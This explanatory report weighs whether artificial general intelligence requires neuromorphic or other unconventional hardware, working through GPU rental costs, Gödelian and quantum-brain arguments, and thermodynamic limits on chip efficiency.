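# Whether AGI needs neuromorphic or other unconventional hardware, and what early systems would cost

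## The question, the hardware and the arithmetic of cost

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the economically valuable cognitive work people do. Today's AI systems run on digital chips that separate memory from processors, a layout that dates from the 1940s. The human brain works differently and uses only about 20 watts. Some engineers, neuroscientists and forecasters conclude that AGI will need different hardware, such as a chip that copies nervous tissue or a device that computes with light, heat or living cells.

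People who say AGI needs unconventional hardware may mean any of three things. The *impossibility claim* is that no digital computer can be generally intelligent, whatever its size or price. The *ruinous-cost claim* is that a digital computer could be generally intelligent, but only at a cost nobody would pay. The *savings claim* is much weaker. It holds that digital computers can do it at an affordable price, but other hardware would do it for less.

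A single digital AGI, at any price, would refute the impossibility claim. Refuting the ruinous-cost claim would require a digital AGI that costs no more than the people who do the same work. The savings claim could still be true in both cases, because it concerns relative price, and only a comparison of the two kinds of hardware on the same finished work can settle it. If either of the first two claims is true, affordable AGI requires new hardware. If only the savings claim is true, AGI can be built on existing kinds of chip, and the new hardware would then compete with them for sales.

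Actual statements often fit more than one of these categories. For example, a reader commenting on the blog post *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* denies that AGI needs brain-like hardware as such, and expects the first scalable version to run as software on general-purpose machines. But the commenter also thinks developers will eventually have to move it to brain-like chips to make it "competitive, affordable, and scalable", at least if they want robots with brain-sized computers. This is mostly the savings claim, since AGI comes first and cheaper hardware later, though the word "affordable" brings it closer to the ruinous-cost claim.

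The post's author, who sees no sign that such hardware will matter for AGI, replied that a computer could be about 10,000 times less energy-efficient than a brain before its electricity cost as much as the local minimum wage. At 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts, the computer would draw 200 kilowatts, which costs $14 an hour at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. Both writers accept that a digital AGI is possible, but they disagree about its price and about how much a small, energy-efficient machine is worth.

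James (2020), in *The Why, What and How of Artificial General Intelligence Chip Development*, puts more weight on size and energy, arguing that software alone cannot make an AGI as compact and efficient as it would need to be. The argument is strong for a machine that must carry its own computer and battery, such as the robot footballer James uses as an example, but much weaker for one in a data centre.

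### How a conventional AI chip works

Conventional hardware means digital transistor chips with separate memory and processors. These include graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed to draw images, and other digital AI accelerators. In a digital chip, each transistor acts as a switch, and the chip stores every number as a string of ones and zeros. A clock, an electrical signal that ticks at a fixed rate, keeps the switches in step. In the H100, the Nvidia GPU used as the reference chip for the costs below, the clock can tick almost two billion times a second.

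Most of the work is matrix multiplication. An artificial neural network consists of layers, and each layer turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers by means of stored numbers, its weights. To get one output, the chip multiplies every input by the weight that links it to that output and adds up the products:

output = (weight 1 × input 1) + (weight 2 × input 2) + …

Each weight therefore requires one multiplication and one addition, or two floating-point operations (arithmetic steps on decimal numbers). The usual measure of computing speed is the number of these operations per second (FLOP/s). The figures are so large that people compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

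The processor has to fetch the weights from memory, which can limit its speed. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 100 million weights, which fill 200 million bytes at 16 bits each. One pass through the layer takes 200 million operations, so the chip does one operation for every byte it fetches. At that ratio, a chip capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second would have to fetch a thousand terabytes every second to stay busy. Operators ease the problem by batching: if they send a hundred users' inputs through the layer together, the chip can use each weight for all hundred users after fetching it once.

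The memory bottleneck is the time and energy spent moving data between memory and processor. Riaz (2026), in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power as a human brain?*, traces its other name, the von Neumann bottleneck, to the computer scientist John Backus in 1978. Riaz also notes that these transfers can take a substantial share of a chip's energy. According to James, artificial neurons occupy only about a tenth of the area of digital neural chips, and memory and control circuits fill the rest.

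Today's leading AI models run on conventional hardware. In September 2026, Riaz called Nvidia's GPUs the default choice for almost any AI task and predicted that brain-inspired chips would work alongside GPUs and ordinary processors rather than replace them.

### Neuromorphic and other unconventional hardware

Unconventional hardware is any computing hardware outside that class. The best-known kind is neuromorphic hardware, which consists of chips organised like nervous tissue, usually with memory beside the processing and artificial neurons that act only when a signal arrives. The name goes back to Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology, who around 1990 was building analog circuits that imitated the retina and the inner ear. Mead had noticed that transistors carrying very small currents behave rather like the channels that let charge through a nerve cell's membrane,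 so a few of them could do a calculation that takes many switches in a digital circuit.

A biological neuron adds up the signals it receives and fires a brief pulse, or spike, when the sum crosses a threshold. The strengths of its connections, called synapses, serve as its memory, so it doesn't have to fetch data from elsewhere. Many neuromorphic chips run a spiking neural network, whose units also send discrete pulses instead of passing numbers at every step. Designers hope to save computation by skipping inactive inputs. If only 5 percent of the inputs to the layer above are active at once, an event-driven chip needs to use 5 million weights, whereas a dense multiplication uses all 100 million, including those whose inputs are zero.

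Neuromorphic hardware can be digital. Jaeger (2020), in *Exploring the landscapes of "computing"*, points to large digital neuromorphic chips from leading manufacturers, which imitate spikes with ordinary switching transistors. If no digital computer could be generally intelligent, these chips could not be either, so their successes can support only the two claims about cost.

The other kinds depart further from the standard design:

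- In-memory computing does the arithmetic inside the memory that stores the numbers, so that they need not move.
- Analog hardware represents numbers by continuous quantities such as voltages and lets the physics do the sums; in a crossbar of memristors (resistors that remember their setting), for instance, currents multiply and add as they flow through the grid.
- Optical hardware computes with light, whose beams can carry and combine many signals at once.
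- Thermodynamic hardware uses the random jitter of warm circuits to draw the samples that probabilistic calculations need.
- Quantum hardware works on qubits, which can hold superpositions of zero and one, and speeds up certain special calculations.
- Living hardware grows real neurons on electrodes and trains them to respond to signals.

These categories overlap, since a neuromorphic chip may be analog and may compute in memory. Usage also varies. Jaeger reserves "unconventional" for attempts to exploit physics directly without using the brain as a model, and treats quantum computing as a separate discipline. According to Jaeger, digital computing has a unified body of theory that its rivals lack, and engineers must do new ad hoc work to transfer a neuromorphic technique from one laboratory to another.

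### Training, running and affordability

Training cost is the one-time cost of producing a model. Running cost, or inference cost, is the cost of using the finished model, per hour or per task. Training requires a total number of operations, while running requires a rate of operations, in FLOP/s, for as long as the system works.

The costs of training and running an AGI can differ greatly. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimate that a human-equivalent AGI would need 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ operations to train and 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s to run. These estimates are high. At the prices they assumed, training would cost $700 billion to $70 quadrillion, and running would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour.

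A large training bill is easier to bear than a large running bill, because every later hour of use shares it:

full cost per hour = running cost per hour + (training cost ÷ total hours of use)

A model that cost $700 billion to train and then worked for 70 billion hours would have a training cost of only $10 an hour. Such volumes are more plausible than they sound, since even a medium-sized profession works hundreds of millions of hours a year, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out. Running cost per hour doesn't fall with volume in this way, because a second worker's worth of output costs as much to produce as the first. Doubts about hardware therefore matter most for running cost.

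A working AGI may therefore come well before an affordable one, meaning one that costs no more to run per hour of human-equivalent work than a human wage. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set the line at $25 an hour in their forecast, which they entered in a contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. They call this "transformative AGI" to distinguish it from a system that is highly capable but too expensive. Their bar includes physical work, for which they assume robots, so it is higher than a bar for cognitive work alone.

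Any such line is partly a choice, because what counts as "a cost nobody would pay" depends on the job. In the same paper, the two forecasters estimate that electricity alone would have to cost about $10 an hour to undercut well-paid knowledge workers, and about $1 to undercut the world's median worker. A system at $250 an hour fails the $25 test but could still find customers, given what some specialists charge.

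### The cost formula

The calculation behind most of these figures is one division:

running cost per hour = FLOP/s needed ÷ useful FLOP/s that one dollar an hour rents

An H100 delivers about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the best case, with low-precision numbers, favourable data and every arithmetic unit busy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took 10¹⁵ as an optimistic average for real work. The memory bottleneck raises the cost of useful computation because a chip costs the same to rent whether it is computing or waiting for data.

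They assumed a price of $2.50 per chip-hour, so one dollar an hour rents 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s. A system that needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s then occupies a hundred chips and costs 10¹⁷ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = $250 an hour. This is ten times the $25 line, so either the system must use a tenth of the computation or the computation must cost a tenth as much.

The $2.50 was a guess at what a very large and efficient operator might pay. The lowest cloud price the two forecasters could find in May 2023 was $4.76. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) gives a median posted rent for an H100 of $3.92 in November 2026, or $3.26 for customers who reserve capacity. For comparison, the cloud provider Nebius raised its H100 price to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. The table applies each price to the same chip at 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s.

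| Basis of the price | H100, per hour | System needing 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, per hour | Useful FLOP/s for $25 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | $2.50 | $250 | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| Lowest cloud price, May 2023 | $4.76 | $476 | 5.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Median reserved rent, November 2026 | $3.26 | $326 | 7.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| Median on-demand rent, November 2026 | $3.92 | $392 | 6.4 × 10¹⁵ |
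| Nebius list price, October 2026 | $4.50 | $450 | 5.6 × 10¹⁵ |

The current cost is therefore about $390 an hour on demand. This is higher than in the 2023 example because the market has not fallen to the price that example assumed. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), which uses a different dataset, reports that H100 rents rose from just under $2 in January 2026 to close to $3 by August. Sarı's index leaves out privately negotiated contracts, so the largest buyers may well pay less than its medians.

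A newer chip lowers the bill only if its speed rises by a larger factor than its rent. Nvidia's B200 rents for a median of $7.99, so it has to do just over twice the useful work of an H100 to match it on cost. If it did two and a half times as much, forty B200s would replace the hundred H100s and the bill would fall to about $320.

Electricity is a small part of each of these totals. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that an H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including power equipment and cooling, which costs about 10 cents an hour at their rate of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. (For the older, cheaper A100, they put electricity at roughly a tenth of the total.) The hundred-chip system would use about $10 of electricity an hour. A device that needed no power but cost as much to buy and house would lower the hourly cost only from $392 to about $382. So at present prices, energy savings alone are weak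 support for the ruinous-cost claim. They would matter more if chips became far cheaper, since $10 is two-fifths of the $25 line.

The formula assumes that the system works at human speed, but a machine that does an hour of human work in six minutes costs a tenth as much per human-equivalent hour. The formula also uses FLOP/s, which is a poor measure for hardware that does no floating-point arithmetic, such as a spiking chip or a dish of neurons. For such hardware, the fair comparison is the cost of a finished task.

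The largest uncertainty by far is how much computation an AGI needs. The prices in the table differ by less than a factor of two, but estimates of the computation differ much more. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders start from the brain and estimate the equivalent of 100,000 to a million H100s, while *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) gives a 75 percent probability that a single piece of high-end retail hardware from January 2023 would be enough.

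## Theoretical arguments that digital computers cannot be generally intelligent

The cost formula assumes that some amount of digital computation would produce general intelligence. People who claim this is impossible argue mostly from logic and physics. Their main obstacle is the Church-Turing thesis, a claim about computation from the 1930s.

### The Church–Turing thesis

The mathematicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently defined what it means to calculate by following rules. Turing's definition uses an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one step at a time, according to a fixed table of instructions. Church's definition looks different but covers exactly the same calculations. The Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can carry out any calculation a person could do by following a definite procedure. A digital computer can imitate any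 Turing machine until it runs out of memory. Jaeger therefore puts universality first among the strengths of digital computing, meaning that a digital program can solve any information-processing task that someone can specify in formal logic.

Applying the Church–Turing thesis to brains takes a further assumption, because a brain isn't obviously following a procedure. This assumption, often called the physical Church–Turing thesis, is that a Turing machine can simulate any physical process as accurately as desired. It is unproven, but *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) notes that there is no known natural process that a Turing machine can't simulate. If the assumption is true and the brain is a physical system, a digital computer with enough time and memory could do whatever a brain does.

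"Enough" may be an enormous amount. Chirimuuta (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, stresses the difference between what a computer can do in principle and what it can feasibly do. An algorithm that needs longer than the age of the universe is computable but useless. The thesis therefore counts against the claim that digital computers cannot be generally intelligent, but leaves open the claim that making them so would be ruinously expensive.

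Jaeger describes several differences between digital and other computing. These differences affect cost, but none of them makes a task impossible for a digital computer. In the standard digital model, a program takes an input, processes it without further contact with the world, and returns an output. A brain responds to a continuous stream of signals as they arrive, and a digital machine can keep up only by finishing each small task before the next one comes. Jaeger also expects that engineers will have to train many non-digital systems instead of programming them, and that small differences between devices may force them to train each one separately. Developers of a digital model can copy it onto thousands of identical chips.

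### The argument from Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. The logician Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, a sentence that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in the system". If the system is consistent, it cannot prove the sentence, and so the sentence is true. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, built an argument about minds on this result:

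1. Every machine is a concrete instance of a formal system.
2. For any consistent machine that can do simple arithmetic, there is a formula that it cannot produce as true.
3. Human beings can see that this formula is true.
4. Therefore no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

*The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that if Lucas is right, nobody could build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as humans, even in principle.

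The physicist Roger Penrose later recast the argument to derive a contradiction, and Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* gives the steps. Suppose that a formal system F captures all of a mathematician's reasoning. She knows that her reasoning is sound, so she knows that F is sound, and that it stays sound if she adds the assumption that F captures her reasoning. She can then see that the Gödel sentence of this enlarged system is true, though the system cannot prove it. F therefore does not capture all of her reasoning, which contradicts the supposition.

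Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not establish truths by a method they could know to be sound, according to *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020), which is sympathetic to his argument. They might still use a sound method that is too complicated for them to check, or one that sometimes errs. Penrose tries to rule out the first possibility by arguing that mathematicians ought to be able to know all the procedures available to them, which is hard to accept if the procedure is the wiring of a brain.

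Most replies dispute the claim that humans can see that the system's Gödel sentence is true. Gödel's theorem shows only that the sentence is true if the system is consistent, and the system can prove this too. To know that the sentence itself is true, a person must know that the system is consistent, and nobody could be sure of this for a system as complicated as a human mind.

Turing had already suggested another reply, which *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* describes as giving up hope of consistency. Mathematicians make mistakes and correct them, and a machine can do the same. A chip may follow its rules of arithmetic perfectly while the program running on it makes false statements about mathematics, so Gödel's theorem does not limit those statements. *Goedel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2021) adds that, besides proving theorems, mathematicians choose what to assume,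 by a fallible process that follows no precise calculus, and it finds no reason why a machine could not do that too.

Logicians have mostly sided with the critics. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, proves general theorems implying that Lucas's own arithmetic would be inconsistent. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) traces all these anti-mechanist arguments to misreadings of the theorem. According to *The Code of Mathematics* (2018), Gödel himself concluded only that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any Turing machine or there are arithmetical truths that the mind can never prove. He believed the mind was superior, but he did not claim that the theorem alone established this.

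Even a sound Gödelian argument would show only that machines cannot recognise certain mathematical truths, not that accountancy, law or even most of mathematics depends on recognising them. Most neuromorphic chips would face the same limit, since a Turing machine can simulate them.

### Quantum processes in neurons

Penrose concluded that the brain must use physics that no computer can simulate. He suggested that gravity makes large quantum superpositions, in which a system is in a combination of two states at once, collapse on their own in a way that no algorithm can reproduce. His proposal needs this new process because a digital computer can simulate ordinary quantum mechanics, though often extremely slowly.

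Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed that these collapses occur in microtubules, hollow protein cylinders about 25 nanometres wide that help cells keep their shape. In their theory, orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), many of a microtubule's protein units, called tubulins, enter a superposition together. The more tubulins take part, the sooner the superposition collapses, and each collapse is a moment of consciousness. The theory would show that digital computers cannot match human understanding only if understanding is not computable, gravitational collapse is not computable either, and superpositions in the brain last long enough for gravity to end them.

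Rucker (2020), in *A Note on the Lucas Argument*, calls the Gödel argument fallacious but treats the quantum proposal as a completely distinct issue. It does need its own test, and physicists have concentrated on how long the superpositions would last. Any interaction that reveals which state a system is in destroys its superposition, a process called decoherence. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated its speed. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross a membrane roughly 10 nanometres thick, so a neuron that was both firing and resting would have a million ions on both sides at once. A single collision with a water molecule or another ion reveals which side an ion is on. Each ion has about 10¹⁴ such collisions a second, and one collision anywhere among the million is enough:

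survival time ≈ 1 ÷ (10⁶ ions × 10¹⁴ collisions per second) = 10⁻²⁰ seconds

Tegmark calculated a decoherence time of 10⁻¹³ seconds for microtubules, considering only the electrical influence of the nearest ion. Thought and speech take hundredths of a second or more.

*Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, by Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, agrees that superpositions of whole firing neurons are unlikely, but says that Orch OR never relied on them. It objects that Tegmark's microtubule model assumes a separation of 24 nanometres between the superposed states, whereas Orch OR requires a separation of only about the width of an atomic nucleus. With this and other corrections, it calculates a much longer decoherence time than Tegmark did. *Quantum Models of Mind* then found a mistake in how Tegmark's critics had treated temperature.

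| Superposition | Duration in seconds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron both firing and resting, calculated | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ | Tegmark |
| Microtubule, calculated | 10⁻¹³ | Tegmark |
| Microtubule, recalculated | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | Hagan and colleagues |
| Microtubule shielded by ordered water and gel, estimated | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | Hagan and colleagues |
| Needed by the original Orch OR theory | 2.5 × 10⁻² | Ma and Wang |
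| Needed by the 2014 version | 10⁻⁷ | Ma and Wang |
| Observed in a microtubule experiment | 10⁻⁸ | Ma and Wang |

Ma and Wang (2026) give the last three figures in *Quantum theories of consciousness* and think that still shorter times, down to 10⁻¹² seconds, might also suit the theory. But collapse within 10⁻⁷ seconds already requires 10¹⁵ tubulins, about one in ten thousand of those in the brain. If the number required is inversely proportional to the time, collapse within 10⁻¹² seconds would need ten times as many tubulins as a brain contains.

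Supporters have some experimental results. Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, points to evidence that inhaled anaesthetics act on microtubules, and Ma and Wang describe rats that became harder to anaesthetise after receiving a microtubule-stabilising drug. However, most of the evidence for quantum effects comes from preparations outside the living brain, and *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness* finds no empirical support for long-lived coherence in microtubules at body temperature. The gravitational part is also unresolved. According to *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective*, an experiment has refuted a related collapse model that predicted radiation, but it does not rule out Penrose's version, which predicts none.

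These experiments could show that quantum effects occur in neurons without supporting the claim that digital computers cannot be generally intelligent. A long-lived superposition that obeyed ordinary quantum mechanics would still be computable, though simulating a brain would then take more computation, perhaps vastly more. To establish impossibility, someone would have to show that the collapse of the superposition is non-computable and that intelligent behaviour depends on it, and no experiment described here tests either.

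### Networks with infinitely precise weights

A machine could also exceed a Turing machine without new physics if it computed with exact real numbers. In the 1990s the computer scientists Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag studied recurrent neural networks, whose units feed their outputs back into the network. What such a network can compute depends on the numbers allowed as weights. According to *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018), a network with whole-number weights is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states; with fractions as weights, it can simulate any Turing machine; and with arbitrary real numbers, it can compute more than a Turing machine can.

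The extra power comes from the digits of the network's real-valued weights, which are infinite in number and need not follow any rule. The hundredth binary digit of a weight might record whether the hundredth program in some list ever stops, a question that no Turing machine can answer for every program. A network with that weight could read off the answers one by one. *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) explains that these networks match Turing machines "with advice", which receive extra information that they could not have computed themselves. If the brain is such a network, it can do things that no digital computer can.

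The problem is noise. To use the hundredth binary digit of a weight, the network must hold that weight steady to about one part in 10³⁰. An analog signal with 1 percent noise carries only six or seven usable binary digits, and the rest are lost. The usable digits form a fraction, and a network with fractional weights is no more powerful than a Turing machine. Hagan and colleagues, who favor the view that the brain is non-computable, reject this route for a different reason. Neurons release their chemical messengers in discrete packets, so the chemistry of the synapse is not continuous in the required way.

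Later work by Siegelmann and Jérémie Cabessa partly avoids the objection about noise. They showed that networks whose weights change over time have the same extra power even if every weight is always zero or one. No single weight then has to be precise, because the pattern of changes carries the unlimited information. But this pattern must itself be non-computable, and if it comes from the environment, a digital computer with a sensor could receive it too.

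### Energy and the material of minds

Many philosophers infer from the Church–Turing thesis that minds are substrate-independent, meaning that thinking can run on any suitable material. In *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, Thagard (2022) argues that substrate independence is false because real information processing depends on energy, which in turn depends on the material.

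Thagard uses "depends" to mean that changing one thing causes important changes in the other, in this case changes in speed and energy use. He cites an estimate that an artificial network the size of a human brain would draw half a gigawatt on conventional computers. At the 7 cents per kilowatt-hour used earlier, that is $35,000 an hour for electricity alone, 1,400 times the $25 line. Such a machine would be too expensive to hire, but it would still work, and Thagard accepts that his argument does not make artificial intelligence impossible. The argument supports the claim that the cost would be ruinous, but only if the power estimate is right and an AGI has to resemble a brain that closely.

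Chirimuuta develops this into a more careful argument about feasibility. An arm that signals only "up" or "down" conveys one bit, whereas an arm at one of 64 distinguishable angles conveys six, but the richer code is harder to transfer to another object, such as a flag or a candle. Brains evolved under tight energy limits, so they probably exploit every useful property of living cells, including the chemical signals that artificial neural networks leave out. Reproducing all of this on a digital chip would take enormous resources. Chirimuuta concludes that human-like AGI on digital hardware is not feasible, and that living tissue may be the only practical route. The argument also counts against present neuromorphic chips, since most of them copy only the electrical pulses.

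Neuroscientists have not settled how much chemistry a working model of the brain needs, and Chirimuuta acknowledges that one highly simplified model of the visual cortex did surprisingly well compared with a detailed one. More importantly, Chirimuuta uses "human-like AGI" to mean a system that has consciousness and understanding and gets them by approximating the brain's own processes. Chirimuuta explicitly allows that artificial networks could have an "alien" kind of intelligence, and an AGI in the economic sense could be one of those networks.

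### Consciousness and competence

The neuroscientist Christof Koch has argued that no conventional computer will ever be conscious, whatever program it runs. He relies on integrated information theory, a contested theory on which consciousness depends on how strongly the physical parts of a system affect one another as a whole, not on what the system computes. On this view, conventional chips have the wrong physical structure, so even a complete simulation of a human brain would not make them conscious.

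Two machines could therefore behave identically and differ in consciousness. Koch says an AI on such a chip would not be conscious like a human brain "however intelligent it might behave". Futurism's *Neuroscientist*, a report on his interview with ACM News, begins with researchers' hopes for AGI and attributes to Koch the claim that they will never achieve it on conventional computers. None of the Koch quotes in the report support this, because they concern consciousness and the report treats them as claims about competence.

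Ma and Wang distinguish access consciousness, which is the availability of information for reasoning, reporting and controlling action, from phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience feels like. Cognitive work requires the abilities to reason, report and control action. Koch's argument is about phenomenal consciousness, and it would limit AGI only if some jobs could not be done without feeling, which integrated information theory does not establish. Thagard remarks that a simulated ocean wave is not wet, and perhaps a simulated mind feels nothing. Even so, employers pay for the answer to a calculation, and a simulated calculation gives the same answer as a real one.

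### Which arguments bear on cost

If Lucas, Penrose or the super-Turing argument were right, conventional chips could not provide the missing ability at any price, but the cost of all other work would stay the same. Koch's argument has no effect on running cost.

Of these arguments, only Thagard's and Chirimuuta's can change the cost estimate, by raising the FLOP/s figure in the cost formula. Chirimuuta leaves the size of the increase to future research. If an AGI had to simulate the brain's chemistry, and this took a thousand times more computation, the system in the earlier example would cost about $390,000 an hour instead of $390. The cost would not change if the AGI could leave out the chemistry, as today's artificial networks do.

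## Physical limits on energy and data movement

The cost formula depends on how many operations an AGI would need, which Thagard and Chirimuuta argue about, and on the price of each operation. Physics sets a minimum for that price, because a conventional chip turns electricity into heat at every step. If that minimum were high enough, digital AGI would stay unaffordable even if the chips were free.

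### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information releases heat. The Landauer limit is the minimum heat released by erasing one bit at a given temperature.

A box containing a single gas molecule shows where the limit comes from. Suppose the molecule's position stores one bit, with the left half of the box meaning zero and the right half meaning one. Erasing the bit means setting it to zero whatever it was before. To do this, someone can push a piston in from the right until the molecule has only the left half to move in. The molecule keeps hitting the piston, so the push takes work. One molecule at temperature T in a volume v exerts a pressure of kT ÷ v, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Halving a box of volume V therefore takes

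work = ∫ (kT ÷ v) dv, from v = V/2 to v = V, = kT ln 2

The molecule is no hotter at the end than at the start, so all of this work leaves the box as heat. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, it comes to

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

Erasing a bit reduces its possible states from two to one, so its entropy falls by k ln 2. By the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. This holds for any device that erases information, however it works, including analog chips and brains.

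Current chips use far more energy per operation than the Landauer limit. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate that the H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² sixteen-bit operations per joule. That is 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, roughly 240 million times the limit. (CMOS is the standard technology for digital chips.)

Engineers could never recover most of that factor, because one floating-point operation erases many bits. An AND gate, for example, outputs one only if both inputs are one. An output of zero could come from any of three input pairs, and the output doesn't show which. A multiplier contains many such gates. Ho and colleagues start from a 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, of which about 30 switch at a time. The number of switches grows with the square of the number of digits, as in long multiplication, so a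 16-bit multiplication needs sixteen times as many, or about 480. At one Landauer limit per switch, the minimum energy is 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, and the gap shrinks to a factor of half a million.

The switches must also be reliable. A transistor keeps its state by means of an energy barrier, and the chance that random heat carries it over a barrier of height E is roughly e^(−E/kT). If the barrier is only kT ln 2 high, that chance is one half and the bit is worthless. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and a clock rate of 1.83 billion ticks a second, so if a tenth of them switch at each tick, the chip makes about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switches a second. Keeping this down to one error a second takes a barrier of about 44 kT, or 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. That is some 60 times the Landauer limit, within the one to two orders of magnitude that Ho and colleagues allow for reliability. The gap is now about 8,000.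 (They print the limit itself as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is kT without the ln 2, but their ranges are so wide that the slip makes no difference.)

A computer could in principle go below the Landauer limit by never erasing information. Reversible logic keeps enough information to reconstruct every input, and adiabatic circuits charge and discharge slowly so that they can recover most of the energy. But engineers would have to redesign the devices substantially, and Ho and colleagues leave such machines out of their estimate.

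### Voltage, leakage and wires

Charging a wire or a transistor's gate takes ½CV² of energy, where C is its capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt) and V is the voltage. Halving the voltage would cut the energy to a quarter, so lowering the voltage is the obvious way to save power. Today's chips run at about 0.7 volts.

Transistor physics makes it hard to lower the operating voltage much further. A transistor blocks current with an energy barrier that the gate voltage raises or lowers. Electrons have a range of thermal energies, and the number able to cross the barrier falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) for each kT of barrier height. For one electron at room temperature, kT corresponds to 26 millivolts. A tenfold change in current therefore takes at least 26 × ln 10 ≈ 60 millivolts, known as the limit of 60 millivolts per decade. A swing of 300 millivolts can change the current by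 a factor of 100,000, which is enough for a good switch. A swing of 36 millivolts, the theoretical minimum for working logic, changes it by a factor of only about four. Ho and colleagues doubt that complex circuits could ever work at that voltage, since correcting the errors would probably use up the energy savings.

Leakage, the current that flows through a transistor when it is supposed to be off, becomes a limit earlier. A chip runs more slowly at low voltage, so its transistors leak for longer during each operation. Ho and colleagues cite one analysis in which total energy is lowest at about 0.2 volts, and another in which practical chips need 0.5 volts, with 0.2 to limit leakage and 0.3 to deliver enough current. Lowering the voltage from 0.7 to 0.2 volts would reduce the energy about twelvefold, while lowering it to 0.5 would only halve the energy.

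Engineers have leakage under control at normal voltages. Older flat transistors each leaked around 10 billionths of an ampere, so 80 billion of them would waste 520 watts, most of the H100's 700-watt power limit. In the 2010s manufacturers moved to FinFETs, transistors whose gate wraps around a raised fin of silicon. By the same calculation, 80 billion FinFETs leak about a hundredth of a watt.

The energy used by wires is harder to reduce, and chips now contain kilometres of wire. A shorter wire takes less energy to charge, but capacitance per centimetre has stayed at about 2 picofarads since at least 2007, and making wires thinner hardly lowers it. At 0.7 volts, charging one millimetre of wire takes about 0.05 picojoules (a picojoule is 10⁻¹² joules). Sending a 16-bit number one millimetre can therefore take 0.8 picojoules if every wire has to charge, slightly more than the H100 uses for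 an operation.

### How much headroom ordinary chips have

Ho and colleagues combined these constraints into an estimate of the best that conventional chips could ever do:

energy per operation = (switches × energy per switch) + (wires × length × capacitance per length × voltage²)

Nobody knows how far each quantity can fall, so they gave each one a range, such as 30 to 3,000 switches per 4-bit operation and 0.1 to 0.6 volts. They then drew many random combinations and calculated the efficiency of each. The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. By the same square rule as before, that equals 2.9 × 10¹⁴ sixteen-bit operations, about 207 times the H100's efficiency. The standard deviation is a factor of five, so the remaining improvement could plausibly be anything from 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

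Efficiency has been doubling about every 2.7 years. At that pace, chips would use up the possible 207-fold improvement in about 21 years, or by the mid-2040s, but the pace may not last. The industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues use projects a supply voltage of 0.6 volts, transistor spacing falling from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, and no reduction in capacitance per length. These changes would make wires only about 1.7 times more efficient. Most of the 207-fold improvement would have to come from smaller transistors and lower voltages than the roadmap projects, or from simpler circuits, since the H100 uses roughly ten times as many transistors per operation as a bare multiplier needs.

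The ceiling provides a test of the ruinous-cost claim. By the earlier estimate, an H100 uses about 10 cents of electricity an hour, including cooling, to deliver 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s. If hardware were free, $25 an hour would today buy the electricity for about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. If chips and their cooling became 207 times more efficient, it would buy about 5 × 10¹⁹. An AGI that needs less than that could in principle become affordable on conventional chips. But at the 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate, electricity alone would exceed $25 an hour even after that efficiency gain, costing about $47 to $470. The physical limit therefore supports the ruinous-cost claim only if the highest estimates of the computation AGI needs are right.

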